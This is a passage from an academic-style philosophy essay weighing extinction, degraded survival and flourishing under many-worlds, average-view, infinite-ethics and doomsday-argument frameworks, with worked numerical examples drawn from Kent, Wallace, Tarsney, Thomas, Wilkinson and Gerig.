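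Extinction would not be a safe choice either. On Everett's theory, almost any attempt to end humanity would fail in a few branches, and the survivors there might be living in the ruins of the attempt. So the worst outcome is probably about equally bad under every policy, and the rule has to fall back on its tie-breaker, which selects the policy that gives the least weight to the very worst outcome. A government could at least try to work out which policy that is, but the tie-breaker could still favour near-universal extinction over a future that is good almost everywhere.

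### A penalty for inequality

A milder approach keeps the weighted sum but subtracts a penalty for inequality between branches. Kent allows for this with a "distribution engineer", who adds terms that depend on the utilities of pairs of branches. One simple version uses the average gap in value between two branches picked at random, each with a chance equal to its weight. This gap is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 100 = 48 for policy A, about 44.8 for B and about 58.5 for C.

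Subtracting a tenth of the gap from each policy's score gives 35.2 for A, about 36.6 for B and about 34.2 for C. B still ranks first, and A now ranks above C instead of tying with it. Subtracting the whole gap gives −8, about −3.7 and −18.5. Extinction in every branch scores 0 and involves no inequality, so it then ranks above all three policies, even B, under which everyone has a life worth living. Anyone who dislikes inequality between branches needs to keep the penalty small or hold that equality achieved by having no people has no value.

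*Inequality Penalty*, a summary of remarks by Carroll, concludes that people who care about equality, or are merely averse to risk, will make different decisions if they believe in many worlds. That is right about equality, but a risk-averse person may not decide differently. In a single world, she could subtract the same tenth of the gap because she dislikes uncertainty, and would then rank the policies the same way. Believing in many worlds will change her decisions only if she minds inequality between real people more, or less, than she minds risk.

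### Plans that later branches would abandon

Wallace's broader objection to strategies like these is that an agent's later selves may refuse to carry out her plans. Percentile rules violate his requirement that preferences be consistent over time. Kent's example is someone who earns money for each second spent in a deadly radiation field, but the same problem can arise with extinction.

Suppose a government judges policies by the outcome at the 5th percentile, and a useful technology causes extinction in 0.1% of the remaining weight each year. Over one year, humanity survives and benefits in the branch at the 5th percentile, so the government accepts the technology. Over 52 years, extinction would occur in just over 5% of the weight, so the government would refuse to commit to it for that long. But each year's government would renew it for another year. After a thousand years of renewals,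 humanity would be extinct in about 63% of the weight, a result the first government would have rejected.

Wallace's objection to branch counting applies here too. People can live with occasional conflicts between what they want now and what they will want later, as when someone asks a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine, but they can't live with such a conflict every time they branch.

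Kent replies that the rule gives a definite answer once we fix a timescale, and that most important decisions come one at a time. The conflict also disappears for people who care only about the worst branch or only about the best. The first group will refuse the technology unless there is no risk, and the second will accept it unless survival is impossible. Kent also thinks strict consistency over time is an unrealistic standard. People's values change, partly because of their earlier decisions, and nobody can predict exactly how.

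A related dispute is about wanting variety among one's successors. The philosopher Adam Elga suggested that a student who prefers physics to history might like one successor to study each. Wallace asks what would stop the historian from switching to physics, since this would do the physicist no harm. If the student really wouldn't switch, studying history as part of such a plan must be worth more to him than studying it otherwise, and the weighted sum can allow for that. Kent disagrees, saying he could consistently want his successors to include a king and a beggar while knowing that the beggar would do everything possible to become a king. Wallace himself says that sending a copy of oneself to do an unpleasant job, and preventing the copy from shirking it, would be callous but not irrational.

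Kent seems right that a conflict with one's successors isn't a contradiction, but it is still a serious problem for a government, which has very little power over later generations. If a government wants stagnant societies in some branches for the sake of variety, the people in those societies have to stay stagnant for the benefit of a pattern they will never see. The policy depends on its victims' cooperation, so it is unlikely to work for a million years.

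### Splitting the timeline

Kent asks why a divided society shouldn't settle its disagreements by developing in different ways along different branches. Some people who worry about extinction have suggested something similar, called splitting the timeline. Humanity would use a quantum measurement to choose between strategies for avoiding a catastrophe, so that it tries each one in some branches.

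Suppose a government has time to produce only one of two vaccines against the plague. Whether each vaccine works is an unknown fact that is the same in every branch. Each has a 50% chance of working, and the chances are independent. If the government picks one vaccine and uses it everywhere, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving in all the branches and a 50% chance of surviving in none. If a quantum coin makes the choice, half the weight gets the first vaccine and half gets the second:

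| | Survival everywhere | Survival in half the weight | Survival nowhere |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One vaccine in all branches | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Quantum coin | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The chance that humanity survives somewhere rises from 50% to 75%, since it dies out everywhere only if both vaccines fail. But each branch still has a 50% risk of extinction, and the expected surviving weight is still 50%, so tossing the coin doesn't change the weighted sum. Only someone who cares how outcomes are spread across branches has a reason to toss it.

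The quantum measurement has to determine something that affects the danger. Using one to choose the colour of a house also splits the world, but the same pandemic then occurs in both branches. Proponents have suggested, for example, that a large funder could use a measurement to decide whether to invest in an AI company. They have also proposed supplying quantum random numbers to the public, in the hope that many small differences would add up.

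A critic of the idea offers a case in which the coin seems even more useful. Suppose speeding up AI research would either raise the chance of catastrophe to 98% or reduce it to zero, and slowing it down would have the opposite effect. The two possibilities seem equally likely. The government could decide by a method that gives the same answer in every branch, such as a digit of π that nobody has looked up. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 98% = 49%. If the government uses a quantum coin instead, branches with half the total weight are certain to get the safe strategy, and each future branch still has an overall 49% risk.

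The other percentages depend on what the 98% means. It could be the chance that some further unknown fact makes the bad strategy fatal in every branch, or the share of later branches in which it is fatal.

| | Same choice everywhere | Quantum coin |
|---|---:|---:|
| *98% is a chance about a fixed fact* | | |
| At least 40% of the weight survives | 51% | 100% |
| At least 40% of the weight ends in catastrophe | 49% | 98% |
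| *98% is a share of branches* | | |
| At least 40% of the weight survives | 50% | 100% |
| At least 40% of the weight ends in catastrophe | 50% | 100% |

On both readings, the government has replaced uncertainty about whether things will go well with near certainty that they will go well in some branches and badly in others. Someone who thinks it is good in itself that humanity survives somewhere may welcome this. But the coin also makes it more likely that a catastrophe happens somewhere, which counts against using it if that is bad in itself.

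A more basic difficulty is that some branches would probably survive anyway. Quantum noise already leads to different decisions in different branches, and eventually to different people, because it affects how parents' genes mix. If a government is evenly divided between two vaccines, it probably picks each one in some branches without any special device, and an ordinary coin toss may work just as well as such a device.

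Defenders of the proposal reply that some dangers may be hard to avoid by accident. Small random events, for example, are unlikely to have prevented the Industrial Revolution except in very strange branches. If human extinction is similarly hard to prevent, such events alone will give survival only a tiny weight. This is plausible, but it means that the coin gives more weight to surviving branches that already exist, rather than creating the first one. The coin therefore adds nothing for someone who wants only that humanity survive somewhere.

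Randomising can also make decisions worse. Suppose the first vaccine has a 60% chance of working and the second still has 50%. Choosing between them with a fair quantum coin reduces the expected surviving weight from 60% to 55%, but raises the chance of some survival from 60% to 80%. A biased coin that gives the second vaccine just 1% of the weight raises the chance of some survival by the same amount, and reduces the expected surviving weight only to 59.9%. So anyone who cares purely about survival somewhere should use a very biased coin, which has little more effect than ordinary noise. Someone who prefers a fair coin must want a substantial share of the weight to survive, and needs to say how large a share is enough.

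### At least one good branch, and no hellish ones

It can still be reasonable to want at least one good branch. A person whose relatives are all in danger may care about how many of them survive and, separately, about the family not being wiped out. The same goes for anything whose value counts only once, as Frick's view of humanity might imply. If two strategies are equally good on average, wanting at least one good branch is a decent reason to divide the weight between them, provided the survivors wouldn't exist otherwise. But it is a poor reason to give up much expected survival, because the people in the lost branches gain nothing when others survive elsewhere.

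Wanting no hellish branches seems similar to wanting at least one excellent branch, since each preference depends only on an extreme outcome and ignores its weight. But Price suggests a moral difference, because he finds unequal good luck much less objectionable than unequal bad luck. A believer in Everett's theory might buy a lottery ticket in all her branches, accepting a trivial loss in most of them so that one successor becomes rich. Few people would accept the reverse, in which most successors gain a little and one endures torture. The people in a hellish branch can object to a policy that put them there for others' benefit, while those who miss the jackpot have little to complain about.

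So the wish to avoid hellish branches has the stronger moral basis, but it is harder to satisfy. Everett's theory makes it almost certain that humanity flourishes in some branches, and almost as certain that a few branches are terrible. If each of these facts counts only once, as a fixed good and a fixed evil, they add the same amount to every policy and cannot help a government choose. But a government can change the weight of each kind of branch. Someone moved by Price's argument can penalize hellish weight more heavily, as Wallace allows. With a penalty of −100, policy C loses to A, and with a still heavier penalty, even a very small hellish weight would justify accepting more extinction. But because the penalty then shrinks with the weight, a hellish weight of one trillionth need not outweigh everything else.

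## When value depends on who else exists

Kent's rules compare one branch with another. On some other views, the value of a life depends on how well everyone else lives, including people no policy can affect. The simplest is average utilitarianism, or the average view, on which one population is better than another if its average welfare is higher. Few philosophers endorse it, but it avoids the repugnant conclusion, because a population of lives barely worth living has a lower average than a population of excellent lives, no matter how large it is.

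The background population consists of everyone who exists whatever we do. On the additive view, it adds the same amount to the value of every option, so we can ignore it. On the average view, though, whether extinction here is better than degraded survival may depend on how well people live in other worlds.

### Survivors who lower the average

Suppose the background contains N people with average welfare b, and n further people would have welfare w. Adding them changes the average from b to (Nb + nw)/(N + n). The difference is

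(Nb + nw)/(N + n) − b = n(w − b)/(N + n).

This is positive if w is above b and negative if it is below. It makes no difference whether the lives are worth living.

Let a trillion people flourish elsewhere with an average welfare of 6, and let a degraded future here contain ten billion people at 2. Then N = 10¹², b = 6, n = 10¹⁰ and w = 2. If humanity survives here, total welfare rises by 2 × 10¹⁰. But the average changes by

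10¹⁰ × (2 − 6)/(1.01 × 10¹²) ≈ −0.04.

On the average view, extinction is therefore better, although the survivors would have been glad to live and would have harmed nobody.

This reverses if the people elsewhere are miserable. If the trillion people elsewhere have an average welfare of −3, the same ten billion survivors raise the average by about 0.05. They would raise it by about 0.02 even if their own welfare were −1. The average view then ranks hellish survival above extinction, only because life elsewhere is worse. That is hard to believe, and is one reason the average view has so few defenders.

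### What happens when the background is large

If the background is much larger than the group we might add, N + n is nearly the same as N, so the change in the average is roughly n(w − b)/N. Since N is the same for every option, ranking the options by their averages is much like ranking them by n(w − b), which is how a critical-level view ranks them if its threshold is the background average, b.

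Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose we can add either population X, with x people, or population Y, with y people. For each population, subtract b from everyone's welfare and add up the results to get its critical-level value, C(X) or C(Y). If C(X) is greater than C(Y), then adding X also gives the higher average as long as

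N > [x × C(Y) − y × C(X)] / [C(X) − C(Y)].

One of their examples, slightly adapted, shows how this bears on extinction. Ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. They can raise their own welfare to 2 and be the last generation, or stay at 1 and be followed by 100 billion people at 1.5. If nobody else ever exists, average welfare is 2 if they are the last generation and about 1.45 if they are not, so it is better to be the last generation. Adding more future people at 1.5 would not change this, because the average could never exceed 1.5.

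With an added background whose average welfare is 0, the critical-level value is 2 × 10¹⁰ if humanity ends and 1.6 × 10¹¹ if it continues. According to the formula, about 4.3 billion background lives are enough to make survival better on the average view too. With five billion, average welfare is 1.33 if humanity ends and 1.39 if it continues.

The theorem covers only finite populations with at least one member, and it requires the background's average to stay the same as its size grows. How large the background must be depends on the options being compared. A background that is large enough for a choice about one generation may be too small for a choice about the next billion years.

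Variable value views hold that extra lives matter less the more people there already are, so they resemble the total view in small populations and the average view in large ones. With a large enough background population, they also turn into a critical-level view whose threshold is the background average, but there is no general formula for how large the background must be. Many views that penalise inequality similarly turn into additive views that give more weight to benefits to the worse off.

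An exception is the view that each person's welfare counts for less, by a constant factor, than that of the next worse-off person. With a large background, the critical level becomes the highest welfare that anyone in the background has. If a few people elsewhere have superb lives, nearly any survival here, including most flourishing, makes the world worse. Tarsney and Thomas show that adding one person just below the best background level can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it. They call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy" to them.

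A large background also makes reducing the risk of catastrophe more valuable on the average view. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion present people, each with a welfare of 1, who face a 50% risk of catastrophe. If they avoid it, 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2 will follow. Average welfare in the background is 0. On the average view with no background, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth a sacrifice of about two billionths of a unit of welfare by each present person. With 10²⁰ background lives, it is worth about 0.02 units each, which is ten million times as much and nearly the same as on the critical-level view.

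They conclude that even believers in the average view may have to give great priority to humanity's survival. But this assumes that future people will live better than the background average, and they point out that the same reasoning favors extinction if future people will live worse. If the 10²⁰ background lives had an average welfare of 6, the present generation should give up about 0.04 units each to make extinction one in a billion *more* likely. For degraded survival, then, a large background makes it more important to know the average, but we can't infer the average from the background's size.

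### Mice, aliens and the critical level

The actual background includes all the humans and other animals that have already lived. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them die each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting each mammal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts for less than a human, still leaves about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population.

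Most wild animals die young, so their average lifetime welfare is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If they make up most of the background population, the average view is in practice almost the same as the total view, and the plague's survivors, at +1, are worth having. A trillion flourishing people elsewhere would hardly change this. With 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals at zero, the average would be about 0.000009, and adding ten billion people at 2 would raise it. So the earlier result in favour of extinction holds only if we ignore animals or assume that flourishing people outnumber them.

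People might well outnumber animals. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in a preprint of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, suppose that a typical planet with life produces 10²³ animals, and that one such planet in a million gives rise to an interstellar civilisation of 10³⁵ individuals. On these figures, members of such civilisations would outnumber animals by a million to one. Their welfare could be very high, very low or anything in between. Everett's theory and an infinite universe would both supply a vast background population, containing stagnant and hellish societies as well as flourishing ones. We therefore can't infer from the existence of many worlds alone whether welfare in degraded survival is above or below the average.

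The average view gives strange results whatever the critical level is. If it is zero or below, adding a huge number of lives barely worth living can be better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones. If it is well above zero, adding people in torment can be better than adding people with good lives. In the earlier example of a trillion people at 6, adding ten billion people at 2 lowers the average by about 0.04, but adding one billion people at −10 lowers it by only about 0.016. On this view, a small hellish future is then better than a larger one in which everyone's life is worth living. Tarsney and Thomas find such implications nearly as counterintuitive as the repugnant conclusion.

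They also describe how outsiders could exploit people who hold the average view. Suppose everyone in our galaxy accepts it, while the inhabitants of Andromeda want to maximise total welfare. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of small animals with bland lives and send us proof. The background average would then be close to zero, and we would start acting like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a weighty objection, because nearly everyone is open to some form of exploitation.

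### Averaging within branches or across them

On Everett's theory, one can either take an average for each branch and then weight the averages, or pool everyone in all the branches and take a single average. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about extinction.

Suppose a choice leads to two branches of equal weight. In the first, ten billion future people have a welfare of 10. The second has either no people or ten billion people with a welfare of 4.

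| | Second branch empty | Second branch has 10 billion people at 4 | Better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average within each branch | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | (10 + 4)/2 = 7 | Survival |
| Average of everyone pooled | 10 | (10 + 4)/2 = 7 | Extinction |

The empty branch's score of 0 in the first row is a stipulation, because the average welfare of nobody is zero divided by zero. Tarsney and Thomas leave empty worlds out of their theory because the average view does not rank them. If an empty branch scored anything above 4, extinction would be better on both methods.

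Including past people avoids the stipulation, since no branch of our future is then empty. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with an average welfare of 2. Survivors with an average welfare of 4 now raise the average on both methods. In general, averaging within branches compares the survivors with everyone else in their own branch's history, while pooling compares them with everyone in every branch. The two methods disagree when the survivors live better than their own ancestors did but worse than people in the multiverse as a whole.

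We face a similar choice in a single world when we are uncertain which outcome will occur. We can maximise the expected average welfare, or we can maximise the expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people. Tarsney and Thomas use the first rule but note that the philosopher David McCarthy and colleagues have argued for the second. If the two branches above were equally likely outcomes, the rules would give the same figures as in the table.

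But believers in many worlds have a reason to pool that believers in one world lack. If there is only one world, pooling includes people who may never exist, whereas on Everett's theory they all exist in the same universe. Someone who judges a universe by how well its inhabitants live on average therefore seems to have no reason to average over only one branch.

However, the consequences of pooling are hard to accept. Suppose the values 100, 5 and −50 in the three policies are levels of average welfare, and every inhabited branch has the same number of future people.

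| Policy | Average within branches (empty = 0) | Pooled average |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: 40% flourishing, 60% extinction | 40 | 100 |
| B: 38% flourishing, 62% degraded | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| C: 45% flourishing, 45% extinction, 10% hellish | 40 | 72.7 |

Pooling puts A far ahead, and C ahead of B, because the extinct branches drop out of the calculation. Policy A would still score 100 if humanity flourished in branches with only 1% of the weight and died out in the rest. If past people count too, they dilute the averages, but the only harm from extinction is still the loss of whatever the missing people would have added to the average.

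The pooled average also depends on the size of the remnant. If degraded branches have only a thousandth as many people as flourishing ones, B's pooled average rises to about 99.8, almost equal to A's. A few thousand survivors per generation would barely lower the average. If one averages within branches instead, the degraded branches keep their full weight however few people live in them.

Pooling is probably the more faithful way to combine the average view with Everett's theory. If so, that counts against the average view, because extinction in 99% of our future branches would then be no loss.

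### Whether unreachable people should count

A defender of the average view could reply that distant aliens and prehistoric mice shouldn't affect our decisions. Bostrom has discussed such a rule, called a causal domain restriction, under which we judge an action only by its effects on the part of the world we can influence. The background then includes only the people in that part who will exist whatever we do.

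Tarsney and Thomas object that this means giving up the idea of making the world better. A policy could raise the average in our own future while lowering it in the world as a whole, and it is hard to see why that should count in the policy's favour.

The restriction can also make people with the same values work against each other. Suppose Ana acts today and Ben acts tomorrow, and each wants the highest average welfare in their own future. Ana can create one person who lives only today with welfare 0, or one who lives only tomorrow with welfare −1. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6.

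If Ana creates today's person, Ben ignores that life because it is over and creates the one person at 6, which gives Ana an average of 3. If she creates the miserable person instead, Ben must count that person in his average. He then adds three people at 5, for an average of 3.5, because adding one at 6 would give only 2.5. Ana prefers 3.5 to 3, so she creates the miserable person. Both of them would have preferred today's person at 0 followed by three people at 5, which gives Ana an average of 3.75 and Ben an average of 5.

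Even with the restriction, much of the background remains, because most choices hardly affect how many animals or people will live at each level of welfare over the next century. On Everett's theory, the restriction excludes branches that have already separated from ours, but not the branches of our own future. A government choosing between policies A and B would still have to decide whether to pool those future branches.

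It does seem absurd that the value of the plague's survivors depends on the lives of mammals sixty million years ago. But the absurdity comes from comparing the survivors with others at all, not from including the wrong ones. On an additive view, unreachable people matter fully but don't change the ranking, so nobody has to decide whether they count.

### Infinite totals

That advantage seems to disappear if the universe already contains an infinite amount of welfare, because the total stays infinite whether the plague survivors' lives are worth +1 or −1. The average view has the same problem, because n(w − b)/(N + n) approaches zero as N grows without limit. On both views, extinction, degraded survival and flourishing would then be equally good.

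In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) regard this as a mistake about how to extend additive views. Suppose two infinite worlds contain the same people in the same places, and everyone has a welfare of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The second is clearly better, though both totals are infinite. One should therefore compare the worlds person by person, or place by place, and add up the differences.

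In their illustration, one outcome has the values 0, 1, 1 at three locations and the other has 1, 0, 0. Both have the value 1 at each of the infinitely many other locations. The differences are −1, +1 and +1, followed by zeros, so the first outcome is better by 1. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan defended this principle in the 1990s, and nearly every later proposal that extends additive views to infinite worlds agrees with it.

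This restores the usual ranking. People who never exist count as zero, so the plague's survivors add 400 million units if their lives are worth +1 each and subtract as many if they are worth −1. Other regions are the same either way, so they cancel out. Tarsney and Thomas similarly suggest repairing non-additive views by ranking finite changes in an infinite world according to the critical-level view. But this requires an average for the infinite background, and it is unclear how to define one.

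Real choices also involve risk. One repair, based on a proposal by Bostrom, is to work out how much an option changes the expected value at each location and then add up these changes. Tarsney and Wilkinson use a weaker principle that is compatible with this. For every possible value at every location, they multiply the value by how much the choice changes its probability, then add up the results. Effects that nobody can predict then cancel out. If a distant person will be happy when a coin lands heads under one policy, and when it lands tails under another, her prospects are the same under both and we can ignore her.

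Another way to keep totals finite is to give people less weight the further away they are. This favors people who are nearby, and it does not always work. As *On Infinite Ethics* points out, welfare can grow as fast as the weights shrink, which makes the weighted total the infinite sum 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. If everyone were a million times better off, the total would still be infinite, so the improvement would not change the ranking.

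### Why ratios need a measure

Adding up differences works only if the result does not depend on the order in which we add them. Suppose one option is better than another by 1 in infinitely many regions and worse by 1 in infinitely many others. If we list two gains for every loss, the running total grows without limit. If we reorder the same regions to list two losses for every gain, it falls without limit. Tarsney and Wilkinson require the sum to be the same in every order, so their principle does not rank these two options.

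Our own choices could lead to such cases, even though they directly affect only finitely many people. Some decision theorists treat a choice as evidence about what one's exact copies will choose. On this view, every choice in an infinite universe bears on infinitely many regions, with good survival in some and hellish survival in others.

The claim that gains are more common than losses requires a measure, which is a rule for assigning proportions to infinite collections. Finding one for an inflating universe is difficult, and cosmologists call this the measure problem.

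A toy model shows how much average welfare can depend on which civilisations we count. Suppose an inflating universe produces ten times as many new civilisations in each age as in the age before. Half of them settle into stagnation after one age, with an average welfare of 2. The other half reach a flourishing state after two ages, with an average welfare of 8. Each settled civilisation has the same number of people. If we follow every civilisation from birth until it settles, half stagnate and half flourish, so the average is 5. But if we count only those that have settled by some date, the stagnant ones include an extra age of births and outnumber the flourishing ones by ten to one. The average is then (10 × 2 + 8)/11, or about 2.5. Choosing a later date gives the same average, because births keep increasing tenfold with each age.

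A remnant with a welfare of 3 is above the background average under one measure and below it under the other, even though both measures describe the same universe. On a critical-level view that uses this average as its threshold, survival is therefore better than extinction under the first measure and worse under the second. Everett's theory avoids this problem because branch weights give the proportions directly. But if each branch contains an infinite universe, the problem returns within every branch.

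### The long-term future in an infinite world

Longtermism is roughly the claim that the moral value of what we do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future. The usual argument for it is based on the vast number of people who might live then. That number seems insignificant in an infinite universe, but Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that the argument still holds in most cases. If we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if nothing else existed.

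They think this is approximately our situation. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and the universe will eventually run down until it cannot support life as we know it. In some cosmological models, random fluctuations will keep producing brains forever after that. What we do now may influence which brains appear, but nobody can foresee how, so those effects cancel out.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to carry out infinitely many computations and so simulate infinitely many minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider such scenarios improbable but not impossible. Suppose that preventing extinction raises the chance of infinitely many lives with a welfare of +1 from 50% to 51%. Under their principle, prevention is then infinitely better, and no finite sacrifice could outweigh it. This strengthens the argument for longtermism,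 but if the lives have a welfare of −1 instead, the same increase is infinitely bad. If the future might contain both infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the principle may give no ranking.

This affects flourishing and degraded survival differently. A stagnant society of ten thousand people per generation is much less likely to create universes than one that settles the galaxy, but it still might, because it could recover. If any chance of an infinite effect takes priority, then the comparison between extinction and the plague's survivors depends on the tiny probability that their remote descendants would create universes, and on whether that would be good, rather than on the survivors' hunger. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to want a limit on how much value there can be.

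### Value with an upper limit

On a bounded view, additional good things bring an outcome's value closer to a maximum it cannot exceed. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) discusses such views while comparing raising the probability that we avoid a future with almost no value with raising the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. If most futures with survivors are nearly as good as the best possible one, there is more to gain from survival than from improvement.

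*No Easy Eutopia* surveys both bounded and unbounded views of value and concludes that most plausible ones are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best. It reaches this conclusion even though an upper limit on value seems to make near-best futures likely, because a merely good future could already be close to the limit.

The comparison with extinction depends heavily on whether the limit applies to the value of the whole universe or only to what our civilisation adds. Suppose that a total welfare of T has the value 100 × T/(T + 10¹²), which approaches 100 as T grows. Suppose also that a degraded future contains 10¹¹ units of welfare and a flourishing one contains 10¹³.

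If the limit applies to our contribution, the degraded future is worth about 9 and the flourishing one about 91. Degraded survival is then worth about a tenth as much as flourishing, rather than a hundredth. Policy B beats A whenever degraded survival is worth more than about 3.2% of flourishing, so applying the limit changes the better policy from A to B.

Suppose instead that the limit applies to the whole universe, and that 10¹⁵ units of welfare exist elsewhere. The universe is already worth about 99.9. The degraded future adds about 0.00001 and the flourishing one adds about 0.001, which is again nearly a hundred times as much, so A is better. With so much welfare elsewhere, we are on the flat part of the curve, where added value is almost proportional to added welfare, so the limit greatly shrinks the value of everything we do without changing how our options rank.

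If total value has an upper limit, an infinite universe with enough good in it may already have reached that limit, and then nothing we do can improve it. Applying the limit only to what we add avoids this problem, but requires a reason to treat what we add differently from what anyone else adds. It also faces the same objection as ignoring people we can't reach. Two civilisations that cannot see each other would each count their own first achievements at nearly full value, while an impartial observer who saw both would count them for less.

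Under Everett's theory, it also matters what the limit applies to. If it applies to each branch separately, B beats A as before. But if it applies to the weighted total of all our future branches, the limit doesn't change how a government should rank policies whose outcomes depend only on branching. A higher total always has a higher value on the curve, however flat the curve is, so the policy with the most weighted welfare, which is A with these figures, still comes first.

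## What our place among observers says about survival

A choice between policies depends on how likely their outcomes are as well as how good those outcomes would be. Some philosophers and physicists think that our place in history is evidence about the probabilities. About 100 billion people have lived so far and none has settled another planet, which may be evidence about how many people will ever live. This evidence could change our estimates of how likely extinction and degraded survival are, but not how good or bad either would be.

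### An early birth rank

The best-known argument of this kind is the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds* (Gerig, 2012) introduces it with an urn that holds either ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, or a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You think both equally likely, and then you draw number 7. The chance of drawing it is 1 in 10 if the urn holds ten balls and 1 in a million if it holds a million, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that it holds ten.

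In the doomsday argument, the balls are people and the numbers are their birth ranks, their places in the order of all human births. Suppose humanity will include either 2 × 10¹¹ people, if it dies out within several centuries, or 2 × 10¹⁵, if it spreads to other planets. According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the actual observers in some reference class, such as all humans. Your chance of having any particular early rank is then 1 in 2 × 10¹¹ if humanity is short-lived and 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ if it is long-lived. The first chance is 10,000 times the second, so if you started with even odds, you should become about 99.99% confident that humanity will be short-lived.

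The usual reply is that you are more likely to exist if there are more people. Gerig illustrates this with a story in which God prepares a million numbered rooms and starts putting one new person in each. If the Devil exists, he destroys the remaining rooms once there are ten people. You find yourself in room 7, which seems to make the Devil's existence almost certain. But if God picks each person at random from a vast pool of possible people, you are 100,000 times more likely to exist if God fills all the rooms, and this exactly cancels the evidence from your room number. The general rule, called the self-indication assumption (SIA), is that your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. The philosopher Dennis Dieks first used it against the doomsday argument in 1992.

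### Many civilisations

If the universe contains many civilisations, the doomsday argument changes even for people who reject SIA. Knobe and colleagues argue that it then supports a conclusion about civilisations in general. They suppose that each is either short-lived, with Nₛ people, or long-lived, with Nₗ. Let f(S) and f(L) be our estimates of how frequent the two kinds are before we consider our birth rank. (In an infinite universe these frequencies need a measure, such as the growing sphere.) The revised estimate for the short-lived kind is

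[f(S)/Nₛ] / [f(S)/Nₛ + f(L)/Nₗ].

In words, multiply the estimated frequency of each kind by the chance that a random member of such a civilisation has our rank, then divide the result for the short-lived kind by the sum of both. With the same population sizes as before and both frequencies at 1/2, this is

(2.5 × 10⁻¹²) / (2.5 × 10⁻¹² + 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 99.99%.

Knobe and colleagues conclude that nearly all civilisations are short-lived, which they call a "universal doomsday".

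They also show that once the frequencies are settled, birth rank tells us nothing further about our own civilisation. Suppose we know that exactly half of all civilisations are short-lived. Before you learn your rank, the probability that you live in one of them is not 1/2, because most people live in the long-lived ones. It is

Nₛ f(S) / [Nₛ f(S) + Nₗ f(L)] = 10¹¹ / (10¹¹ + 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.01%.

Learning that you have an early rank then multiplies the odds by 10,000 and brings the probability back to 1/2. Every civilisation that gets this far, whether short-lived or long-lived, has exactly one person with rank 100 billion, so having that rank is no evidence about which kind you are in.

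Oddly, our rank changes nothing if we know that half of all civilisations are short-lived, but if 1/2 is only our estimate, our rank raises it to 99.99%. Gerig traces this to an ambiguity in S. In the prior estimates, S means that a randomly chosen civilisation is short-lived, but in the chances of having our rank, it means that our own civilisation is. He recommends instead comparing theories about the whole universe, such as one on which all civilisations are short-lived and one on which all are long-lived. If we start with even odds between these two, our rank makes the first 99.99% likely. The figure is therefore correct for someone who is sure that all civilisations share the same fate but doesn't know which.

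Few people are sure of that. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, allow any fraction f of civilisations to be long-lived. If long-lived civilisations have R times as many people as short-lived ones, the chance that a random observer is as early as we are is 1/(1 + f(R − 1)). Our early rank therefore favours small values of f. If every value of f was equally likely beforehand, the probability that our own civilisation will be long-lived comes to

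1/ln R − 1/(R − 1).

With R at 10,000, this is about 11%. The prior probability was 50%, so the loss is serious but far from a fall to 0.01%. The result is worse if a civilisation has to survive several independent threats and we are equally ignorant about each. Their formula gives these figures for the same R:

| Threats to survive | Chance of a long-lived civilisation before considering rank | Chance afterwards |
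|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.7% |

Nobody knows how many threats there are, and assumptions about the number strongly affect the estimated chance of survival. Gerig and colleagues compare two priors that start from nearly the same chance of survival, assuming that long-lived civilisations are a billion times larger than short-lived ones. The final chance is about 2% under the prior that treats very large numbers of threats as extremely improbable, and about four in a million under the prior that treats them as less improbable. The universal argument may well give some reason for pessimism, but the strength of that reason depends on prior beliefs for which we have hardly any evidence.

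### Particular and universal dooms

The cancellation has a practical consequence. Knobe and colleagues distinguish dooms that threaten only us from dooms that threaten civilisations everywhere. The orbit of an asteroid heading for the Earth has no connection with the orbits of asteroids around other stars, so our birth rank gives us no reason to think such an orbit more likely than astronomers would otherwise estimate. But the number of asteroids in a typical solar system may depend on how solar systems form. If that process produces more asteroids than we think, civilisations everywhere will tend to die out early, and our early rank is evidence that it does. Knobe and colleagues therefore recommend worrying more about how many asteroids remain undetected than about the orbit of each one. Similarly, they would worry less about whether some nearby star will explode than about whether exploding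 stars are deadlier than we believe.

The plague that threatens to leave ten thousand survivors could involve both kinds of danger. Whether its virus spreads in cold air is a fact about one virus, so our birth rank is irrelevant to it. The danger would be a universal doom if civilisations generally learn to make deadly viruses long before they learn to stop them.

### Theories with more people

SIA removes the universal version too. Suppose two theories agree on the number of civilisations, but all civilisations are short-lived on the first theory and long-lived on the second. With the population sizes used above, the second theory implies 10,000 times as many people, so SIA favours it by 10,000 to 1. Our early birth rank favours the first theory by the same factor, so the original odds are unchanged.

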